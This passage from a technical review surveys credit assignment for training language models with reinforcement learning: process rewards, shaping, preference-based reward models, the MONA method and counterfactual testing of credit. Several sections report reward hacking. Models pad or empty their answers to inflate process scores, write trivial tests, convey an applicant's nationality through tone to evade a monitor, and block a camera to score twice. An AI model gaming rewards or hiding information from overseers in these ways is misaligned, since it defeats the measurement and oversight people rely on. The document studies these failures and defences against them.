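Beam search with the combined score was over 8 per cent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, but that comparison changes both the search and the score. A comparison with beam search using Q alone isolates the effect of the advantage, and there the combined score was about eight times as compute-efficient. The paper's abstract puts the gain in compute efficiency over outcome reward models at 1.5 to 5 times, but its results put it at 5 to 10 times.

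Reinforcement learning with the combined score produced accuracy more than 7 per cent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model learned about six times as fast. The trained policies also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a step that makes progress gets credit even when the solution later fails. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies they trained, although the policies soon outperformed it.

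The prover's advantages still have to come from a learned verifier, which trains on success rates estimated from rollouts at each partial solution. When rollouts were scarce, Setlur and colleagues got better results by covering more solutions. When more rollouts were available, they did better by running more of them from each partial solution.

### Rewarding changes in a state function

Extra rewards for steps can change which behaviour earns the most in total. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add them without changing the best policy, a method called potential-based shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, the same change that leaves every advantage as it was. Over an episode of T steps, these additions telescope:

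Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

Rewarding the level of Φ at each step gives no such guarantee. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success and can either answer now or write ten idle sentences first. If the reward for each sentence is the current chance of success, the idle sentences add 9 in total, while a correct answer adds only 1, so the model would do best to keep writing. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, the idle sentences add nothing. Making a mistake and then correcting it also adds nothing overall, because the gain cancels the loss.

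Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded steps with a strong prover's Q-value. The policies learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

### How the prover's advantage differs from shaping

In a mathematics problem, the prover's advantage is V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s), which looks like a shaping reward with Φ equal to the prover's state value. (Where chance affects the next state, this difference would also include luck.) Ordinary shaping would credit a step with its own bonus and all the later ones. If the last bonus uses the actual result R in place of the final state's value, these bonuses add up to R − V^μ(s). Here R is the outcome reward again and V^μ(s) is a baseline, so the choice of prover would not change the direction of the expected update.

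Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own advantage, at the states the previous version of the policy visited. No later bonus cancels this credit, so the prover can change the direction of the update. This is how the prover adds information, but it also means the shaping guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time after step x and 20 per cent after step y, while the prover succeeds 40 per cent after x and 80 per cent after y. Training would favour x with shaping, but y with the combined score whenever α is above 0.25. Favouring y could help if the policy can learn to continue from y as well as the prover does, and would hurt if it can't.

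*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) adds a bonus to the outcome reward that preserves the best policy without telescoping. The bonus is the logarithm of how common a state and action are in past successes relative to past failures, capped in both directions. By Bayes' rule, the uncapped bonus equals the log-odds of success after that action minus the overall log-odds of success, so it scores the position reached. In the running example, the bad action in the easy state gets +1.4 and the good action in the hard state gets −1.4, so the learning algorithm must still subtract a state baseline.

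They nonetheless prove that, in deterministic environments with episodes of fixed length, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises success. The agent can repeat any successful route it has already found, and every step outside the known successes gets the lowest possible bonus, so the agent never gains reward by leaving a successful route and then failing. In robot control, the method trained a large pretrained model about twice as fast. It also worked on real robots, where the proof's assumption of deterministic transitions doesn't strictly hold.

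### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that much of the trouble with process rewards comes from adding them up. They trained a reward model on PRM800K and used it to train other models. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Each step up to and including that one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE approximates this by giving low scores much larger weights before adding them. The table compares summing with taking the minimum, before any baseline, on a solution with invented scores.

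| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Plan the solution | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Make an error | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Draw a valid conclusion from it | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Summing the scores rewards restating and planning even when the solution is wrong. Another planning step with a score of +0.7 would raise the total but not the minimum, so a model can't improve its result under PURE by padding a solution. However, PURE assigns credit less precisely, since the two sound steps before the error get as much blame as the error. This is closer to an outcome reward, which also penalises every step of a failed solution.

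When Cheng and colleagues used summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps. The model learned to write thoughts about the problem without solving it, and by step 80 its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Using the minimum score instead kept training stable for over 200 steps, and the model needed about 30 per cent as many steps to match the accuracy of training on verified answers.

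The summed scores in this experiment measured levels, so each further acceptable step could add to the total. The result provides little evidence about summing changes, because the intermediate levels would cancel. Cheng and colleagues did not test a prover's advantage either.

Minimum scores did not stop reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. At about step 270, the process score rose sharply while the number of correct answers fell. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these harmless openings could not take into account that no solution followed. A response with no steps also has no bad step to lower its minimum score. In another version, a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps led the model to put its whole solution into one enormous step.

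Cheng and colleagues reduced the hacking by adding verified answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy rose to 53.3 per cent, compared with 49.3 for process scores alone and 48.3 for verified answers alone. Without one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 per cent against 60 for verified answers alone, the five-point lead over verified answers would shrink to about 0.6 points. The mixture also had the highest average for two other models, beating verified answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

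### Using process scores when every answer fails

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers are wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that this happened for 45.6 per cent of MATH prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and for 82.9 per cent of prompts in a harder set. VeriGate uses process scores only for these prompts. When some answers are right and others wrong, it trains only on the verified results.

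The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verified answers, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Verified answers, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-level credit on every prompt | 21.7% |
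| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting when the process scores apply made the largest difference. With that restriction, crediting each step separately added only 1.1 points over a single score for the whole solution. VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, by about the same margin. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of about 20 and 12 per cent for their two model sizes. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

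VeriGate's step credit adds up the scores from a step to the end of the solution and subtracts the average of all such sums in the group. If scores lie between 0 and 1, early steps have larger sums because more steps follow them. In a group of ten-step solutions where every step scores 0.5, the sums run from 5.0 down to 0.5, so the first steps get positive credit and the last ones negative credit, although all are equally good. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every sum leaves the credit unchanged, but adding a constant to every step score does change it, because early sums contain more scores. Even so, removing the summation lowered VeriGate's average from 27.8 to 25.3 per cent.

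They checked for reward hacking by scoring the trained models with a second process reward model. On prompts chosen for their difficulty, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but only 0.03 under the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its gains carried over better. But both methods answered under 2 per cent of these prompts correctly, so it is unclear whether VeriGate's higher score under the second model reflects better mathematics.

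*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labelled the steps of solutions without using verified answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. A reward model trained on these labels found errors slightly better than one trained on labels made with access to the correct answer. Access to the answer biased the labels, because the checking model tended to mark flawed steps as correct in solutions that ended correctly and sound steps as wrong in those that didn't.

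Reinforcement learning with their best reward model led to an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for verified answers. However, the reward in that run was the reward model's final verdict on the whole solution, and GRPO spread it evenly over all the solution's tokens, so although checking the steps improved the verdict, the policy received no separate credit for any step.

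## What do reward models trained on human judgements say about single actions?

When no program can check an answer, trainers often ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict those choices. A language model then learns from the reward model's scores. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this training works on whole responses, not single tokens. The prompt is therefore the state and the response is the action.

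People usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same state, so their choices are evidence about the action effect but not about the value of the state.

### The constant that comparisons leave free

The usual model of these choices comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ as

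P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Training adjusts the reward r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Now add to every score a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x,y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + c(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

The predicted preferences and the training loss don't change, so comparisons within a prompt cannot determine c(x), however many there are. They do determine the advantage, because subtracting the policy's average score for the prompt also removes c(x).

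Suppose a reward model has learned scores for the running example with c = −0.5 for the easy prompt and +0.4 for the hard one.

| Prompt | Response | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Easy | Bad | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hard | Good | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hard | Bad | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both columns predict that people will choose the good response 52.5 per cent of the time for either prompt. Either column also correctly identifies the best response to a single prompt. GRPO's group baseline removes the constant too. Average scores can also be used to compare two language models, provided both answered the same prompts.

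The constant matters when someone compares scores from different prompts. A trainer who keeps every response scoring above 0.45 would discard the response worth 0.9 and keep the one worth 0.1. Keeping the higher-scoring half would give an average true reward of 0.15 instead of 0.85. A language model tested only on the hard prompt would also appear better than an identical one tested only on the easy prompt.

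In a conversation, the constant c can distort credit even within one episode, because the second prompt includes the agent's first response, so that response can influence c. Suppose the first response determines whether the user next asks the easy or the hard question, and the trainer adds the scores from both turns. Steering the user to the hard question raises the average second score from 0.35 to 0.55, although the true expected reward falls from 0.85 to 0.15. A baseline for the second turn does not prevent this, because the unearned credit goes to the first response.

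Scores at different points in a single response can be compared safely because the prompt stays the same. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model to give coherent scores to unfinished responses. When a user asks for the capital of Italy and the response is "It is Rome", the score falls at first, then rises sharply at "Rome". Adding "GA", which turns the answer into a town in Georgia, lowers the score. Such changes could be used to credit individual words, just as changes in a critic's value are.

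### How much the constant matters in practice

Mathematically, c(x) can be anything, but its value in a trained network is not random. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30 per cent of responses that each model scored highest gave average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

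They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This state baseline leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all the reward models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three trained on pairwise preferences. The scores from those three therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, although the training loss did not require it. One possible reason is that a single network scores every prompt, so whatever makes a response better than its rival may also raise its score relative to responses to other prompts.

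That information was still far from complete. Most of the shortfall from perfect selection, 0.36 to 0.48 points, came from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Wrong rankings within prompts accounted for less than 0.06 points.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reduced the problem by also training the reward model to match each prompt's average rating. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points compared with training without the averages. Accuracy at comparing responses to the same prompt was slightly lower, at 75.3 per cent instead of 76.1. A benchmark that makes only such comparisons would therefore have given a higher score to the reward model that was worse at selecting data.

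Scores that are good for selecting data still include the value of the state, so a trainer must subtract the prompt's average score before using them to credit actions.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that trainers should also ask people to compare responses to different prompts. They prove that, with enough comparisons and under smoothness assumptions, a Bradley-Terry reward model approaches the true reward up to an additive constant. Comparisons between prompts would replace the separate constants for each prompt with one for the whole data set.

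Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, such comparisons produce more accurate labels, because larger differences in quality make the responses easier to tell apart. In one of their examples, people label 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly, and this rises to 77.8 per cent if variation between prompts quadruples the variance in quality. The extra accuracy comes from the state effect, so comparisons across prompts can help to determine c(x), but the direct evidence about actions still comes from comparisons within a prompt.

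### When the prompt stops mattering

A reward model can also fail in the opposite way, by scoring features of the response and largely ignoring the prompt, so that an action's score hardly depends on its context. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs of this in an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They rescored pairs of responses from two of its training sets with other prompts from the same data. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on its original value.

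They trace the problem to the training data, where each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. A reward model can then predict people's choices from the responses alone. If people mostly chose the longer response, for example, a reward model that scored responses by length would fit the data well.

The swapped prompts are weaker evidence than they seem. Two essays on photosynthesis are both useless answers to a question about tax, but a reader might still prefer the better-written one. A reward model could likewise score both essays much lower without changing the gap between them. A better test uses prompts for which both responses are relevant but the preference should reverse.

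Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

r(x,y) = r₁(x,y) + r₂(y)

They write Δr for the difference in total reward between two responses and Δr₂ for the difference in its prompt-free part. They choose Δr₂ so that, averaged over the prompts that could have produced the two responses, the prompt-related part prefers neither:

E[1 / (1 + exp(−(Δr − Δr₂)))] = 1/2

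Suppose a detailed answer and a one-sentence answer are each equally likely to have come from either of two prompts, one asking for detail and the other for brevity. A reward model scores the detailed answer 3 points higher under the first prompt and 1 point higher under the second. The prompt-free gap is the average of these, 2 points, which leaves prompt-related gaps of +1 and −1. The request for brevity reduces the detailed answer's lead by 1 point, but this is smaller than the prompt-free gap, so the reward model still gives the wrong answer the higher score under the second prompt.

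The split depends on which prompts could have produced the responses. If only one prompt is plausible, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even if the reward model made full use of the prompt. A prompt-free preference can also be correct, since clear and accurate writing is better under most prompts.

Mao and colleagues therefore use the split to choose training examples rather than as a score. Their method trains first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and leaves the others for later. On data in which people had preferred the longer response in 80 per cent of pairs, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter model and ordinary preference data, it raised accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a rival method that adds constructed examples to the data.

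In another experiment, they added copies of training pairs with an extra instruction to write as much or as little as possible, and reversed the preference to match the instruction. Ordinary training on the enlarged data lowered accuracy from 52.0 to 46.4 per cent, and the new method recovered most of the loss, reaching 51.6. However, part of the recovery came from giving priority to the original pairs. RewardBench also does not measure whether the reward model learned to follow the extra instructions.

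In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question altogether from the input of mathematics reward models, which are trained on correct and incorrect solutions rather than human preferences. A language model's single solutions were correct 64.4 per cent of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Using a reward model to choose among 16 solutions raised this to 66.5 per cent with the question and 66.1 per cent without it.

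Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little, but their experiment shows only that it is often redundant. A worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the question, so the reward model may need little else. Changing the numbers in a question altered the scores more than deleting the question did, which could not happen if the reward model ignored it.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) changes the response instead. It compares two longer versions of a preferred response, one that stays on topic and one that drifts off topic but remains polite and fluent. Drifting off topic is a fault only in relation to the prompt, so a reward model that did not use the prompt would be unlikely to penalise it. The paper's proposed method, CARP, increased the difference between the two versions' scores without favouring length.

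### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

People can also compare segments of longer runs, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement. It is then less obvious what they are judging. Most early work assumed that they compare partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards within each segment. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far a segment falls short of the best behaviour from the same starting state. In a deterministic environment without discounting,

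regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state under the best possible policy.

Suppose a delivery van gains 50 for reaching its destination and 1 for each coin it collects, and loses 1 for every move. From ten moves away, V* is 50 − 10 = 40. The table shows three segments of two moves each.

| Segment | V* at start | Partial return | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
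| Drives away and collects a coin | 40 | −1 | 38 | 3 |
| Drives towards the destination | 40 | −2 | 42 | 0 |
| Starts two moves away and arrives | 48 | +48 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that a person would choose the detour over driving towards the destination 73 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent under the regret model. Partial return also ranks the third segment far above the second, although both vans drove perfectly and one only started closer. Regret ranks them equally because it subtracts the value of the starting state.

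A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages. Knox and colleagues use this form for random environments, so that a good decision followed by bad luck has no regret. For two complete responses to the same prompt, the two models make the same predictions, because both responses start from the same state and nothing follows them.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people by teaching online participants the rules of a delivery game like this one and asking them to choose between pairs of segments. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. The game was simple enough for participants to see roughly what the best route was. Someone judging part of a long software repair may not know the best approach and may respond more to visible results.

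People's judgements also depend on how they are asked. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found that they could make people's choices fit a chosen preference model more closely by training people, showing them the relevant quantities or rewording the question. A trainer who wants judgements about decisions can therefore ask for them.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the trainer assumes partial return, the reward model learns the optimal advantage and the trainer treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues examined this mistake in a later paper. If the learned advantages are exact, the mistake doesn't change which policy is best. The best action in each state scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. In a deterministic environment, using the advantage as a reward is potential-based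 shaping with V* as the potential. It can also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a delayed reward.

The danger is that comparing segments of equal length leaves another constant undetermined, because adding the same number to every move's score changes no preference between them. In the delivery game, a move towards the destination has an optimal advantage of 0, and a move away has one of −2. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, making them +1.5 and −0.5. Driving ten moves to the destination earns 15 and ends the episode. Driving back and forth earns 1 every two moves for as long as the episode lasts, so after 30 moves it has earned as much as delivering, and an agent with no time limit would never deliver. If the scores are too low instead, the agent can learn to end the episode early, even in a bad way.

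Knox and colleagues found that comparisons that include time after the end of an episode, when the agent can earn nothing more, help determine the constant. With that correction, mistaking the advantage for a reward did little harm. It is still simpler to treat the advantage as an advantage and pick the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant to the scores then has no effect on the choice, even if the constant differs between states. Knox and colleagues interpret the usual training of chat models this way, since trainers commonly treat each response as a complete episode and give it no credit for the scores of later turns.

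Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the regret model without a separate reward model. It uses a result about agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. If α is the weight of that bonus, the best policy π* satisfies

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the advantages. Leaving out discounting, the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

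P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Σ log π(a|s) in segment 1 − Σ log π(a|s) in segment 2]))

Training adjusts the policy until this formula fits the recorded choices. If α is 1 and the policy gives the two actions in segment 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. If the actions in segment 2 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.20. The formula then predicts that people prefer segment 1 with a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20), or 78 per cent. When people do prefer segment 1, training makes the actions in it more probable relative to those in segment 2.

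The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy cannot include an arbitrary constant that depends on the state. When two segments start from very different states, neither gets credit for the better start. For single responses, with probabilities measured relative to a reference model, the same approach gives direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on preferences. Hejna and colleagues tested their method mainly on simulated robot tasks, using preferences a program generated from regret, so their results support the learning method but do not show whether people judge by regret.

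### Feedback that changes with the learner

Regret compares an action with the best possible behaviour, so it stays the same while the agent learns, but praise and criticism from a human teacher may change. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. Every participant saw the same final performance, but the dog had been improving beforehand for some and getting worse for others. People reacted more positively to the final performance when the dog had been improving.

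An advantage relative to the current policy changes in the same way, and can change sign. Suppose the easy state of the running example also offers a third action, worth 0.5. If a beginner chooses the third action 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, the state value is 0.57, so the middle action, worth 0.8, has an advantage of +0.23. Once the agent chooses the best action nine times in ten and the middle one otherwise, the middle action's advantage is −0.09, as before. A teacher who judges actions by their advantage could therefore praise the middle action at first and criticise it later without being inconsistent.

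MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. If f is a person's feedback on action a in state s, the update is proportional to

f ∇log π(a|s)

The algorithm replaces the advantage in the policy gradient with human feedback. It needs neither a learned critic nor a baseline, because the person has already made the comparison. It provably converges to a local optimum if the feedback follows the advantage, and it was used to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

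A reward model trained on such feedback goes out of date as the agent learns, like any network trained on old advantages. If people's reactions also depend on whether the agent has recently improved, a label without that history is ambiguous. Preferences between two actions in the same state are more stable, because a change in the teacher's standard shifts both ratings equally.

### Training on approval instead of outcomes

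If people already consider an action's future effects when they judge it, training does not have to add later rewards to their feedback. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to limit reward hacking that takes several steps. An agent can prepare such a hack with an action that looks harmless, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits that action with the undeserved reward that follows.

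MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, it trains the agent to maximise

r_now(s,a) + r_approval(s,a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't affect the credit for the action. Approval can still teach long-term behaviour if the overseer predicts the action's later effects well.

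Under MONA, luck in later events and noise from the agent's later actions don't affect an action's credit. An overseer who rates every action in one state too highly does no harm, because no earlier action gets credit for leading to that state. The constant that could otherwise reward an agent for steering a conversation therefore has no effect.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests and for how many of them its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers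 had prompted the model to program badly so that training could improve it, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. By design, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, but stressed how little income was left after expenses for an otherwise identical English applicant.

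When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's decisions changed and MONA's did not. MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The penalty for mentioning nationality may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality indirectly through its tone. The researchers suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

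The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. Agents trained on rewards over many steps learned to do this, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box. Farquhar and colleagues then added errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to learn from more steps of real reward to do the task well, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera.

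### What approval costs

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application and used the result as the approval for the rewriting. The hack returned, because a summary with a hidden hint still led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. Math-Shepherd similarly uses rollouts to label reasoning steps. Such rollouts accurately credit steps for the reward that the trainer measures, including any reward gained by exploiting a flaw in it.

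Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks good to the overseer in advance, which limits it to what the overseer understands. Suppose the agent can distinguish two kinds of state that look the same to the overseer. In 80 per cent of cases, action x is better than action y by 0.10, and in the other 20 per cent, y is better by 0.30. On average x is better by 0.02, so a careful overseer would always approve of x. The agent would learn to choose x even where it can see that y is better, and so lose an average of 0.06 per decision. Learning from outcomes would correct this, but more approvals from the same overseer would not.

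Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it. They describe a range of ways to inform the approval, from overseers who predict the result themselves to research teams, prediction markets and simulations. Making approval depend more on what actually happens lets the agent learn more useful actions that an overseer wouldn't have expected, but also more reward hacks.

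MONA also cannot prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. An agent can also gain in one step by making a bad action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In early 2025 they recommended MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks.

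## How can credit be checked?

Researchers usually judge a credit method by how well the trained agent performs. A higher score does not show that the credit was right, because a method can raise the score in other ways. In the running example, replacing a constant baseline with V(s) halves the number of runs needed, although both baselines give the good action the same average lead over the bad one. In plain gradient ascent, doubling every credit has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which helps if the rate was too low. A method that samples extra continuations uses more computation, and using that computation for more ordinary runs might have helped as much.

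Zhang describes CARL, a method that trains only on the actions about which the policy was most uncertain. In Zhang's own tests, CARL matched the results of training on every action with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. But the policy's uncertainty about an action doesn't measure how much credit the action deserves. For example, a policy can be very unsure which of two wordings to use for the same command when neither wording affects the result.

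One could test whether the credit itself matters by shuffling the credits among the actions of each run. This keeps their sizes and total but destroys any match between credit and action. If the agent learned just as well from the shuffled credits, the benefit would come from something other than that match.

Zhang also checked how 42 papers on credit methods reported their experiments. Forty compared their method with one that credits whole runs, and 39 removed the credit mechanism to see what it contributed. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget between the methods they compared. Ten repeated the training (1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents), and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Many published improvements of a few points could therefore be differences between training runs, though the 42 papers are not a random sample and a gap in reporting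 doesn't mean that a method fails.

### Trying the alternative from the same state

The direct test is to restore the state, have the agent take the action, and let the policy finish the task. The tester then does the same with a stated alternative action, using the same state and policy. After enough runs of each, the tester compares the average returns.

The expected difference is Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′), or the advantage if the tester draws the alternative a′ from the policy each time.

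Zhang states the conditions for an unbiased comparison. The tester must choose states and actions by a declared rule and restore everything about the state that affects the outcome. Both actions must be possible in that state and mean the same thing in both branches. The later policy, time limit, scoring and sources of chance must also be the same. If a stronger model finishes the runs, for example, the test measures the action's worth when that model takes over.

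Both actions need fresh runs, even though using the original run as one of the branches would save effort. Suppose a reviewer picks a failed run in which the agent took the good action in the easy state, and reruns it from that state with the bad action. The reruns succeed 80 per cent of the time. Compared with the recorded failure, the bad action seems better by 0.80, when it is really worse by 0.10. The reviewer chose the run because it had failed, so its result is not a fair sample of what follows the good action.

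The two branches can use the same random numbers or separate ones. Zhang notes that this choice may change the variance but not the quantity measured. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 decides both attempts in the easy state, and each attempt succeeds if the number is below its success rate, which is 0.8 for one and 0.9 for the other. The results then differ only when the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, and the variance of the difference drops from 0.25 to 0.09. Sharing random numbers would probably reduce the variance much less for a language model, because its texts diverge after two different actions and the same numbers no longer lead to similar events.

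### What has to be restored

For a language model, "restoring the state" can mean feeding the earlier text back in, resuming the model from its saved internal state, or restoring the environment it was working in. The first two don't bring back a deleted file or an earlier version of a web page.

Feeding the text back into a model is not quite the same as resuming it. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache. Feeding in the text makes the computer calculate these results again, and they can come out slightly different because computers round their sums and the order in which they add numbers depends on how the software groups the work. These small differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, after which the continuations diverge.

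Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how credit for single tokens in grade-school mathematics problems changes when the model continues from re-fed text instead of its saved internal state. He chose tokens where the model had nearly written something else. The model wrote several continuations after each original token and several after the best alternative, and the token's credit was the difference in success rates. He did this three times with the same random seeds, twice from the saved state and once after feeding the text back in.

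The difference between the two identical passes is the noise floor, which is how much the measurement varies when nothing has changed. Of the tokens with a nonzero credit in at least one pass, 9 to 23 per cent had credit of a different sign, or zero credit, in the other. Feeding the text back raised this share by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Even when the model always chose its most probable next token, which removed sampling from the continuations, the share was 14 per cent for the identical passes and 40 per cent for the re-fed text.

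Most of these changes were between zero and a small nonzero credit, and they showed no clear bias in either direction. The main experiment used only four continuations after each token. If the success rate is about one half, a credit estimated this way has a standard error of 0.35, so new random seeds would also change many of the signs. Because the changes show no clear bias, they largely average out in methods that combine many tokens and runs. The noise matters more when someone uses the credits to pick "critical" tokens. The tokens selected after re-feeding and those selected from the saved state shared 34 to 90 per cent of their combined set, compared with 63 to 96 per cent for the two identical passes.

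Software that adds numbers in the same order however it groups the work removed the problem, and all three passes then agreed on all 395 tokens tested. Matteson has a stake in the subject because he builds a tool for saving a model's internal state, but he recommends this software first, and others made it. His rates apply only to close decisions in one kind of problem.

Environments can also have hidden state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so only the environment could vary. Restored copies with the same random seed agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent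 of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

Agreement among copies is not enough, because they can all be wrong in the same way. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a model's internal state and calls for a comparison with the original run. That comparison must also cover more than the result. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the script retried failed tools and its final score never changed, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

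How exact the copy must be depends on the claim. To estimate an average effect, the restored runs only have to follow the same probabilities as the original, so their tool failures can differ. The tool failures must also be the same when checking whether a different command would have saved one particular run.

### The number of rollouts

Suppose one action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability q. The usual approximation for the number of rollouts needed after each action is

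n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the actions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

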